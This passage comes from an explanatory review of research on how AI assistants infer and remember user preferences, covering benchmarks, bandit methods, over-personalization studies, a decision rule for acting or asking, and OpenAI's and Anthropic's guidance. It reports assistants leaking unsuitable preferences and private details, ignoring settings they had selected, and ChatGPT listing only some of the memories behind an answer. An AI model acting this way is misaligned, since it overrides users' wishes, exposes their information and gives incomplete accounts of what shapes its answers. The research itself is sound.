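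### Scores on PersonaMem-v3

The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and a way of consulting the user's history. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the records with file tools, scored 53.7% overall. The table compares it with three setups of GPT-5.5. One read the whole history, one relied on a written profile that it had updated as it read, and one used a product called Mem0 to search a store of short dated facts. All figures are percentages.

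| Task | GPT-5.5, whole history | GPT-5.5, written profile | GPT-5.5, stored facts | Opus 4.8, file search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| Personalized chatbot answers | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Following changed preferences | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 65.7 |
| Ranking posts in a feed | 33.4 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 29.1 |

The written profile worked best for chatbot answers, although it used only about 1% as much text per question as the whole history. It did worse at ranking posts, which depends on details such as skips and small differences between similar items.

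The ranking task is also the best test of inference here, because its correct answers don't depend on preferences that a model wrote. The assistant ranks sixteen posts and should put first the one the user engaged with soon afterwards. It gets full credit if that post is first, less if it is second to fifth, and none if it is lower. Random ordering would score about 18%, and the best of the eight combinations scored 35.3%. Assistants can therefore learn something about future behaviour from past behaviour, but not much. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can predict exactly what a person will stop to look at next.

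Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines in the written profile. Doubling the profile's maximum size raised the share of ideas that survived from 83% to 91%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. With stored facts, a search can find the right subject without showing that the user's interest in it has ended. When a short-term interest had expired, GPT-5.5 with Mem0 still relied on it in 51% of answers, compared with 26% for the written profile.

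### Keeping count outside the language model

A language model can work out what a request means, but a simpler program may be better at tracking what a user usually chooses. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) separates the two jobs. In its example, a user asks an assistant to order a cappuccino, which six services could do. The language model identifies the type of task, and a small program on the user's device picks the service with the best record for that user. The model then checks whether the request names a particular service. If it does, that service replaces the program's choice.

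They tried two versions of the program. The simpler one divides the number of times a service was the right choice by the number of times the program tried it. This takes account of opportunities, unlike a plain count of successes. But after one success the program may never try the alternatives, and so may settle on a service that the user likes second best. The other version, known as a bandit method, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

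score = estimated success + α × uncertainty

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. A service the program has seldom tried has high uncertainty, so the program tries it now and then.

Gan and colleagues tested these methods with 50 simulated users, who each made 500 requests. The test included 60 services in ten categories. After every choice, the program received feedback on whether it had picked the service the user wanted. In one condition, each user always wanted the same service within a category. In the other, their choices varied at random around a fixed tendency. The table shows percentage accuracy on new requests with Qwen3-30B as the language model.

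| Method | Fixed preferences | Variable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Language model, last five successful choices | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model, full record of successes and attempts | 53.4 | 32.9 |
| Language model, shown the bandit's probabilities | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| Bandit alone | 80.4 | 39.5 |
| Success rates decide, model checks for named services | 82.5 | 41.6 |
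| Bandit decides, model checks for named services | 84.3 | 46.2 |

When the language model saw the bandit's probabilities in its prompt and made the choice itself, it was right only 34.1% of the time for fixed preferences, even though the bandit had ranked the user's favourite first in 82.7% of cases. An assistant given an accurate record of behaviour may therefore still weigh it badly.

The paper also includes a mathematical argument for separating the jobs. It compares the system with a learner that picks each service as often as the user wants it. The average difference between their error rates has an upper limit:

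difference ≤ λ × the language model's own difference + 2(1 − λ) × C / √t

Here λ is the share of requests that name a service, t is the number of requests so far and C is a constant that depends on how well the program learns. The last term shrinks as t grows, so if a fifth of requests name a service, the limit approaches a fifth of the language model's own difference. This holds only if the program's estimates converge on the user's true tendencies, which noisy feedback or a change in preferences can prevent.

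With fixed preferences, the bandit made about 136 wrong choices in the 500 rounds, compared with 126 for the version that used success rates, because trying unfamiliar services causes mistakes. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that the bandit had the lowest total at every level of variability. With variable preferences, exploring reduced mistakes, and the bandit made 265 wrong choices compared with 295 for the other version.

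The test was also easier than real use. A real user may say nothing after a poor choice, or may accept coffee from the wrong café because they are thirsty. The program chooses from a short list of known services, so it can count each one. To infer a preference for frank criticism or gentle explanations, a person or a model would first have to define the options.

### Several explanations for each action

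*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. Its system tries to work out why a shopper acted, using the alternatives on the page. For each action, a model reconstructs the choice set and sorts it into close alternatives, other possible choices and irrelevant items. It then proposes several explanations, each of which must mention both the chosen option and one the shopper rejected.

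The system combines the explanations from each shopping session, removes near-duplicates and keeps up to 50 per person. From these, it writes seven different descriptions of the shopper that could all account for the behaviour. The model also has to consider whether someone with the opposite trait might have acted the same way. To estimate a trait, such as how outgoing the person is, the system combines the seven answers with the average for the general population:

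estimate = (sum of weight × score + α × population average) / (sum of weights + α)

The weights depend on the quality of each description and its evidence. The constant α rises when the evidence is weak. Suppose the descriptions give an average score of 4.5 out of 5 and the population average is 3.2. With a total weight of 3 and α = 1, the estimate is 4.2. With a total weight of 1 and α = 3, it is 3.5. This is a form of partial pooling, since weak evidence moves the estimate only slightly from the population average.

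The tests used real people's Amazon shopping sessions, along with surveys and interviews from the same shoppers. In one test, a model had to predict the shopper's exact next action, such as a click on a particular button. Claude Opus 4.6 was 25.7% accurate with the inferred description, 19.1% with no description and 17.1% with a description based on interviews and surveys. Chen and colleagues point out that their inferred descriptions refer to specific shopping episodes, which may suit this task better than a general account of someone's character. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clicks reveal more about a person than an interview does.

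The other gains were smaller. The system predicted which product categories 27 shoppers would look at in later sessions. It tied with the best competing prompt on F1 but ranked the categories somewhat better (0.70 against 0.66 on a scale up to 1). It also predicted answers to a survey of shopping attitudes with 76.6% accuracy, with partial credit for near misses. Two methods that relied on a single description scored 71.9% and 72.5%.

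The personality results are weaker than they first appear. On a five-point scale, the average error was 0.95 with one description and 0.76 with seven. Guessing the population average for everyone gave an error of 0.84, which was better than using one description. Using the average of the 46 shoppers themselves would have reduced the error to 0.66, lower than with seven descriptions. The correlation between predicted and actual traits was about 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. Much of the improvement may therefore come from less extreme guesses rather than from telling shoppers apart.

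These comparisons also test only the seven descriptions of the person, so they don't show whether proposing several explanations for each action helps. One of the paper's examples suggests a reason for caution. The system inferred that a shopper values "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony" from their choice of one air freshener among eight, but the shopper may have wanted the vanilla scent.

The system could make such errors more likely by giving high scores to unusual explanations, which it does to avoid filling the list with remarks about ordinary shopping. PersonaMem-v3 instead requires a claim to recur many times. Rarity helps to distinguish people when an explanation is right, but an explanation that appears only once may be rare because it is wrong. Cost is another obstacle, as the research version makes about 622 language model calls per shopper, which costs about $79.

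### Predicting people's own answers

A benchmark can avoid model-written preferences by asking the people whose behaviour it records. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for JARVIS-Bench in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*. They recruited 70 people and kept 42, who logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days. Each also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in areas such as food, work, travel and leisure. The researchers then asked 54 language models to predict the answers from different amounts of information.

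| Information about the person | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Full log of daily life | 47.2% |
| Log and a personal profile | about 51% |

With four options per question, random guessing would score 25%. The models did better than that even without any information about the person, because some answers are more common than others. The log added about 12 points, far more than the profile did, and the best model reached 55.0% with the log alone. When the researchers also supplied a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 73.2%.

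However, the logs are only partly real. Models wrote about half of each person's roughly 440 events to fill gaps, and included clues to the person's preferences in some of them. The clues came from a summary of the same survey that supplied the correct answers. Removing the artificial events lowered the accuracy of four models given the log by 2 to 11 points, so the clues may account for a substantial part of the gain from behaviour.

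A model scores 100% only if it matches the participants' own answers. People don't always give the same answer twice, as the repeated film ratings showed, so even a model that inferred someone's preferences well might fall short. Three quarters of the participants lived in the United States, and the 42 who remained were unusual users because they were willing to keep a detailed diary.

Evidence from one part of a person's life was most useful for questions about that part. Removing entertainment events lowered the accuracy of three GPT-5 models on leisure questions by 11 to 14 points. Data from a person's work alone may give an assistant little evidence of how they like to spend a weekend.

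Zhang and colleagues also had ten models predict from the logs when a person would have welcomed help. Participants had marked 111 of 254 moments this way. Predicting "yes" every time would give an F1 score of 61%. The models scored between 54% and 71% when given the events as text, and four did no better than that baseline.

### Acting on scattered evidence

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can apply a user's preferences while arranging deliveries, visits to local businesses and travel bookings. Its 56 fictional users have more than 2,000 preferences, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The assistant never sees these preferences directly and must infer them from conversations and records of browsing, ordering, reviewing and searching, which it receives between tasks. Some of the records reflect a preference, while others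 are irrelevant or misleading. Preferences also appear, disappear and change over time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, completed 45.6% of tasks on average when it could see the full history. It succeeded in all four attempts at only 26.7% of tasks. Memory systems lowered its average to between 42% and 43%, but some weaker models did better with them. Extended reasoning raised GLM-4.5's score from 30.7% to 36.4% but lowered Kimi-K2.6's from 37.8% to 29.3%. A task can fail because the assistant misunderstood the user or because it used a booking tool badly, so these scores don't measure inference alone.

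*Why Bother Me Again?* separates inference from action more clearly. It covers preferences about how the assistant behaves, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Each of the four simulated users has 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life. Over 99 sessions, Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user, reacting to what the assistant does but never naming the preferred setting. The assistant must then choose the right setting in a new task.

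| Memory | Correct choices, average of four models |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| A text file that the assistant reads in full | 59.2% |
| Three systems that search past sessions | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| The correct setting, given directly | 96% or more for every user and model |

Random choice would score 45.2%, so months of simulated reactions added little. Just before the assistants chose, the text given to them included a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases with the text file, but in only 7 of 334 with the search systems, which looked for past messages on the same subject as the current one. In one case, the user had objected to an unrequested reminder. When a similar situation arose, one system retrieved the old reminder but not the stored objection. Search failed in much the same way with the life events in HorizonBench.

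The text file also led assistants to apply preferences in the wrong setting. When a user's preference differed between work and personal life, assistants chose correctly in both settings 14.4% of the time with the file, compared with 21.8% with no memory. One assistant, for example, recorded a personal request to handle one task at a time as a general rule, then applied it at work. The file did help when preferences changed over time. Assistants chose correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, up from 11.2%.

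Assistants did not always follow a setting they had correctly selected. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well after the assistant had received and selected it, compared with 95% for the other settings. One assistant chose to leave out its reasoning, then added a section with three reasons. If its user complains again, a preference learner might wrongly conclude that it had misjudged the preference.

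The four benchmarks differ in how much of their evidence comes from real people.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Source of the correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v3 | Events from pools of real users, with conversations by GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's inferences from the events |
| JARVIS-Bench | Half real diary entries, half model-written events | Participants' own survey answers |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Conversations and activity records for invented users | The researchers' own descriptions |
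| *Why Bother Me Again?* | Reactions of a model playing each user | Television scripts, with a model's reading and the researchers' review |

Only JARVIS-Bench checks inferred preferences against what real people said they preferred. The other three can show that an assistant lost evidence, used an outdated preference or applied one too widely, but not how often its conclusions about real users are right.

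### What OpenAI says about ChatGPT's memory

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Its memory now depends largely on a background process that OpenAI added in 2025 and calls "dreaming". The 2026 version combines many past conversations into a description of the user and updates it as time passes. For instance, it later changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went there.

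Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has concluded about them. They can correct or dismiss details and say which topics it should bring up and when. This gives them a chance to catch a false inference if it appears in the summary and they read it.

OpenAI judges the system on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current, and reports improvements in all three. But its examples rely mostly on things the user has said. In the preference test, ChatGPT should give vegetarian suggestions to a user who has said they are vegetarian. OpenAI's example of an implicit preference is that a user who says they live near San Francisco would want local options. Inferring that is much safer than inferring from a few edits that someone dislikes formal greetings.

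In OpenAI's sample answer about a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT plans around the user's dislike of cramped seating when dining alone and describes their need for air conditioning as unusually strict. OpenAI says such details came from past travel planning but doesn't say whether the user stated them or the system inferred them.

OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it takes to establish a preference, or whether an instruction counts for more than a pattern of behaviour. It also doesn't say how the system allows for users who are in a hurry, buying gifts or asking for someone else, or how often users find that an inferred preference is wrong. A memory system could store a wrong inference about its user and still pass all three of OpenAI's tests, as long as it recalled the inference, applied it and kept its dates current.

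## Whether to act on an inferred preference, ask, or wait

After a user asked for shorter answers in three unrelated sessions, the probability that they generally prefer short answers rose to 0.77. That may be enough for an assistant to shorten its next answer, because the user can easily ask for the long version, but it isn't enough to delete the detailed sections of a report that the user shares with colleagues. The right choice depends on the probability and on how much the assistant would gain by being right or lose by being wrong. The assistant can also ask the user or wait for more evidence.

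### A rule for three options

Suppose the assistant could save a lasting note that shortens all later answers. The note is worth 1 if the user has the preference. If not, it loses 3, since the user will miss details in many answers and may never find out why. Asking first costs 0.2 in time and patience. Assume for now that the user always answers correctly, so the assistant saves the note only when it should. Waiting scores 0. (These values are only illustrative, as are those in the later worked examples.) If p is the probability of the preference, the expected scores are:

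act: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

ask: p × 1 − 0.2 = p − 0.2

wait: 0

Waiting is best when p is below 0.20, asking is best between 0.20 and about 0.93, and acting is best above that.

| Evidence | Probability | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request for a shorter answer | 0.46 | −1.16 | 0.26 | 0 | Ask |
| Three requests in unrelated sessions | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0 | Ask |
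| Typing "keep answers short from now on" | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 | Act |

At a probability of 0.77, saving the note scores barely higher than waiting, but asking scores much higher than either. Asking helps most at 0.75, where acting and waiting score the same. Its gain over the better of the other two options is 0.55 at that point, 0.30 at 0.50 and 0.05 at 0.25.

Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p) × loss, is smaller than the penalty for asking. In the next table, the gain stays at 1 and the penalty for asking stays at 0.2, while only the loss changes.

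| Action | Loss if wrong | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten one answer, with the full version a tap away | 0.1 | Below 0.09 | Never | Above 0.09 |
| Save a lasting note | 3 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| Delete the details from a shared report | 50 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.996 | Above 0.996 |

After a single request, the assistant can therefore shorten the next answer without asking, but it should ask before saving the note. Even the typed instruction, at 0.96, doesn't justify deleting parts of the report without asking.

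A reporter writes in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that they once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered a dislike of lentils ever since. The inference may be right, and a mistake would hardly matter in a list of recipe ideas, but it would matter more if an agent used the same note to order a month of groceries. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI agents that keep records between sessions, that a stored preference can silently fill in the details of such an action. The user then never sees that the assistant could have asked.

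### Annoying questions and wrong answers

The first question of the week may bother the user little, but the tenth will be irritating. Suppose acting on a preference gains 1 if the inference is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. Suppose also that the annoyance of a question, on the same scale, starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each further question. If the assistant has several possible notes to ask about, each with a probability of 0.46, the first question gains a net 0.26, the second 0.16 and the third 0.06. The fourth would lose 0.04, so the assistant should stop after three. If the probabilities differ, it should start with the preferences whose probabilities are closest to 0.75, where a question is worth most. Asking is never the best choice if the annoyance exceeds 0.75.

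Users also give wrong answers. Someone who hears "Do you prefer short answers?" may say yes because they want this one shorter, or just to get on with their work. Suppose 90% of users with the preference say yes, but so do 20% of everyone else. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. After one request, it raises the probability from 0.46 to only 0.79, well short of certainty. The expected score for asking, and saving the note after a yes, is now:

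0.9 × p − 0.2 × (1 − p) × 3 − 0.2 = 1.5p − 0.8

| Probability | Act | Ask, if answers are always right | Ask, if some are wrong | Best choice if some are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | −1.16 | 0.26 | −0.11 | Wait |
| 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.36 | Ask |
| 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | Act |

The range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.20–0.93 to about 0.53–0.88. Below the new range, the answer is too unreliable to justify the note, and above it, a mistaken "no" would too often lead the assistant to reject a preference the user has.

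Better wording can recover some of the lost value. "Was that just for this email, or should I keep all emails short?" includes the most likely alternative explanation, that the user wanted only this email short, so a user with no lasting preference can easily say so. It also covers how widely the preference applies, which a plain yes would leave unclear. However the question is worded, people may still describe the preferences they would like to have and then act differently.

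### Trying a preference out

An assistant can also act on a small scale and observe the response. For example, it might shorten one answer and link to the full version underneath. If 10% of users who prefer short answers open the link and 60% of other users do, opening it has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17, and lowers the probability that the user prefers short answers from 0.46 to 0.13. Not opening it has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

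These figures apply only if every user notices the link. If only half do, not clicking it is much weaker evidence, like skipping an item far down a page.

| Trials in which the user left the link alone | Probability if everyone notices the link | Probability if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

Four trials in unrelated sessions are enough to justify saving the lasting note without asking the user, but only if the link between the behaviour and the preference is clear.

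Waiting would take longer. After the first request, the user would have to ask for a shorter answer in each of the next five sessions to bring the probability above 0.93, and every session without a request would lower the probability. Trials also help after the assistant has adopted short answers. Users who like them stop making requests, so a visible link lets the assistant learn that a user has changed their mind.

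Trying out an inferred preference carries little risk only if the assistant can undo the result. It can easily restore an answer it shortened on the screen, but not an email it has already sent with half the content missing. Stored preferences are harder to undo than they look, because a system may have based other notes or actions on them. Ding and colleagues describe rollback, the ability to reverse a stored record and its effects, as the rarest capability among the agents they surveyed. They classified 435 works and found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing, repairing or giving them up.

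### Over-personalization as a decision error

Over-personalization means applying an inferred preference where it is irrelevant, outdated, unwelcome or unsupported. For example, a user who enjoys jokes asks an assistant for a letter to the tax office, and the assistant puts a joke in the letter. The assistant may have failed to detect that the preference didn't belong there, or it may have been able to detect this and applied the preference anyway.

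Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested which of these happens. They gave four open-weight models a request and a list of the user's preferences, some of which suited the request. In one condition, the models only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress". In another, they only wrote the answer. In a third, they labelled the preferences and then wrote the answer in the same reply. Finally, the models labelled the preferences in a separate call, and the researchers added those labels to the prompt for the answer.

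GPT-5.4 gave each answer a leakage score from 1 to 10, where a lower score means the answer less strongly reflected the preferences it should have left out. The table covers the largest of the three datasets, which has 1,950 preferences. Of these, 1,287 didn't suit the request, and "Correct" is the share of them that the model labelled "suppress".

| Model | Correct, labels only | Leakage, answer only | Correct, labels then answer | Leakage, labels then answer | Leakage, separate calls |
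|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.3 | 19% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.0 | 66% | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.5 | 77% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.4 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Gemma recognised 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but its answers still contained many of them. Labelling preferences before answering reduced this leakage for every model. However, the labels were less accurate when the models also had to write an answer afterwards, and the smallest model's labels worsened most. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the model followed outnumbered correct labels that it did not follow.

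A model could also become too cautious when it decided which preferences to apply and answered in the same reply. Gemma correctly labelled 88% of the suitable preferences when that was its only task, but 64% when it also had to answer, and its answers reflected fewer of the preferences that users wanted than when it only answered. When it labelled and answered in separate calls, its answers reflected about as many as when it only answered, with almost no leakage.

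Jang and colleagues then measured how inclined a model was to apply each preference:

score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model applies the preference. Telling a model that it would have to write an answer next raised the average score, even before it had written anything. For Ministral 3 14B on the same dataset, the score rose by 2.4, which multiplies the odds by about 11. When the next step was only to print "Task completed.", the odds barely changed.

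In nearly every case, a suitable preference was still as likely as before to outscore an unsuitable one, so the models could tell the two apart about as well. But scores for both had risen, so more unsuitable preferences passed the threshold. Under the decision rule, the models behaved as if mistakes had become less harmful. Measuring the average shift on some examples and subtracting it from the scores on the rest raised the smallest model's accuracy on unsuitable preferences from 15% to 71%.

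Extra reasoning did not stop the leakage. With its reasoning mode on, Gemma had a leakage score of 9.6 when it only wrote the answer. Giving GPT-OSS-20B a larger reasoning budget barely changed its leakage.

The results were less encouraging for preferences that the models had to gather from earlier conversation, which are closer to the ones a preference learner infers. The models recognised only 66% to 75% of the unsuitable preferences, even when that was their only task. Separate calls lowered leakage from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2, but for the two Ministral models they worked less well than labelling and answering in one reply. A separate decision helps most when the model can make that decision well. The main tests used models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the leading commercial assistants.

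Telling a model to be careful is a cruder remedy. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses CIMemories, a benchmark of whether models reveal remembered personal details in the wrong setting. Models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing, instead of judging each detail by its context. Errors also accumulated across tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had wrongly revealed 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after forty. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details each time. A leak that seems rare in a single test can therefore become likely for someone who uses an assistant every day.

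### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. A new section of the Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers what a model should do with memories, past conversations and files.

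KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) sets out the Model Spec's main rules on memory. A model should not use or mention something "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that it will reach the wrong audience. A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model must keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask.

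These rules lead to much the same choices as the decision rule. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The user almost certainly still wants to pay the bill, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, so even a small doubt justifies a question. In another example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant. The model may use this in a private answer to her but must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues, because using it there could do more harm, even though the information is just as certain.

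The Spec also warns against using context too little. A model should carry forward earlier preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). In an example the newspaper describes, a user who has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse later asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it immediately would violate the Spec by ignoring the earlier request, but so would refusing outright, which takes that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

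Asking works well here because both requests are explicit and they conflict. The model doesn't need to work out which one reflects what the user "really" wants, and the question takes a few seconds. Asking also interrupts the impulse, as the user originally requested.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several good reasons support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details seem to be one, since fraud, cost and surprise all favour asking. A harder case would be a user who has asked for shorter answers in three unrelated sessions but never stated a general preference. Under the rule about single requests, the model shouldn't assume a general preference, but under the rule about repetition, it shouldn't make the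 user ask a fourth time. With the values used earlier, the best choice is to ask, but a user who hates questions might be better off with a trial. An example like this would have to explain how to weigh the two rules.

Mowshowitz welcomes the Spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. One passage he quotes concerns an angry email the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This rule applies even to an accurate preference learner. An assistant that is 96% sure the user will regret the email may say so, but the user still decides whether to send it.

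In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Offering only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" would be too literal, since they may want several to choose from. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. By the same reasoning, an assistant told to "make this shorter" should cut more than one word, but should not take the request as a reason to shorten every later answer.

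Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape Claude's character, but the two documents give similar advice on inferred preferences. Neither company's advice guarantees that its models will follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest one reason a model might fall short, which is that it can recognise that a preference doesn't apply and still use it.

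### Letting users see and correct inferences

If users can correct a wrong inference, mistakes do less harm, so an assistant can act on weaker evidence. ChatGPT's memory summary lets users make such corrections, though few may check it. In the decision rule, if users catch a share r of wrong notes before they do any harm, the expected loss from a wrong note falls from 3 to 3 × (1 − r).

| Share of wrong notes that users catch in time | Expected loss from a wrong note | Save without asking above |
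|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 2.85 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Giving users a page where they can correct an assistant's notes does almost nothing to justify bolder action if hardly anyone opens it. The lack of a correction also isn't good evidence that a note is right. If 5% of users look at the page and delete every wrong note they find, 95% of wrong notes remain, along with all of the right ones. A right note is then only about 1.05 times as likely to remain as a wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

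More people will notice an inference if the assistant mentions it when acting on it, for example by saying "I've kept this short, as you usually ask for that" and offering an undo button. The user needs to respond only if the inference is wrong. Suppose this notice lowers the score by 0.05 and lets users catch 80% of mistakes in time. At a probability of 0.77, acting with a notice scores 0.58, slightly better than asking, but at 0.46 it scores 0.09, much worse than asking. With these values, it is the best choice between about 0.75 and 0.98. But notices become tiresome too, and people may learn to ignore them as they ignore cookie banners.

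Users can correct only what they can see, and VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT shows some but not all of the memories behind an answer. A user could delete every listed memory and still get an answer shaped by an unlisted one. The model also produces this list itself, separately from the logs that businesses use to trace what an AI system retrieved, and the two may not match. Under the Model Spec's higher standard, a model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately.

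Some users prefer to limit where memories apply, which saves them from checking each one. ChatGPT's project-only memory keeps conversations in a project separate from those outside it. In *ChatGPT release notes*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as the memory feature he had most wanted. He had asked for control over which old conversations ChatGPT considers, as fine-grained as possible without being frustrating to use. This separation limits the scope of every inference, including those the user never discovers. It also blocks useful inferences, so someone who likes short emails may have to say so again in each project.

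Other users turn memory off. Taylor (2026), in *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT’s Memory*, describes how stale preferences, errors and contradictions slowly built up and made answers worse. In one case, a Kanye West quotation in his custom instructions led ChatGPT to try to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible". Turning memory off also removes the good inferences, so a user who does it has presumably decided that sorting them from the bad ones isn't worth the effort.

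A correction also has to last. Suppose a user deletes the note "prefers short answers", but the three requests that led to it remain in the chat history. A background process that rereads the history may infer the same preference and restore the note. Ding and colleagues warn of a related failure, in which a deleted record survives in other records that the system derived from it. To prevent both, the system has to delete anything it derived from the note and keep a record that the user rejected the note. That rejection should count for more than the three requests, because it is explicit feedback about the general preference, while the requests were about particular answers.
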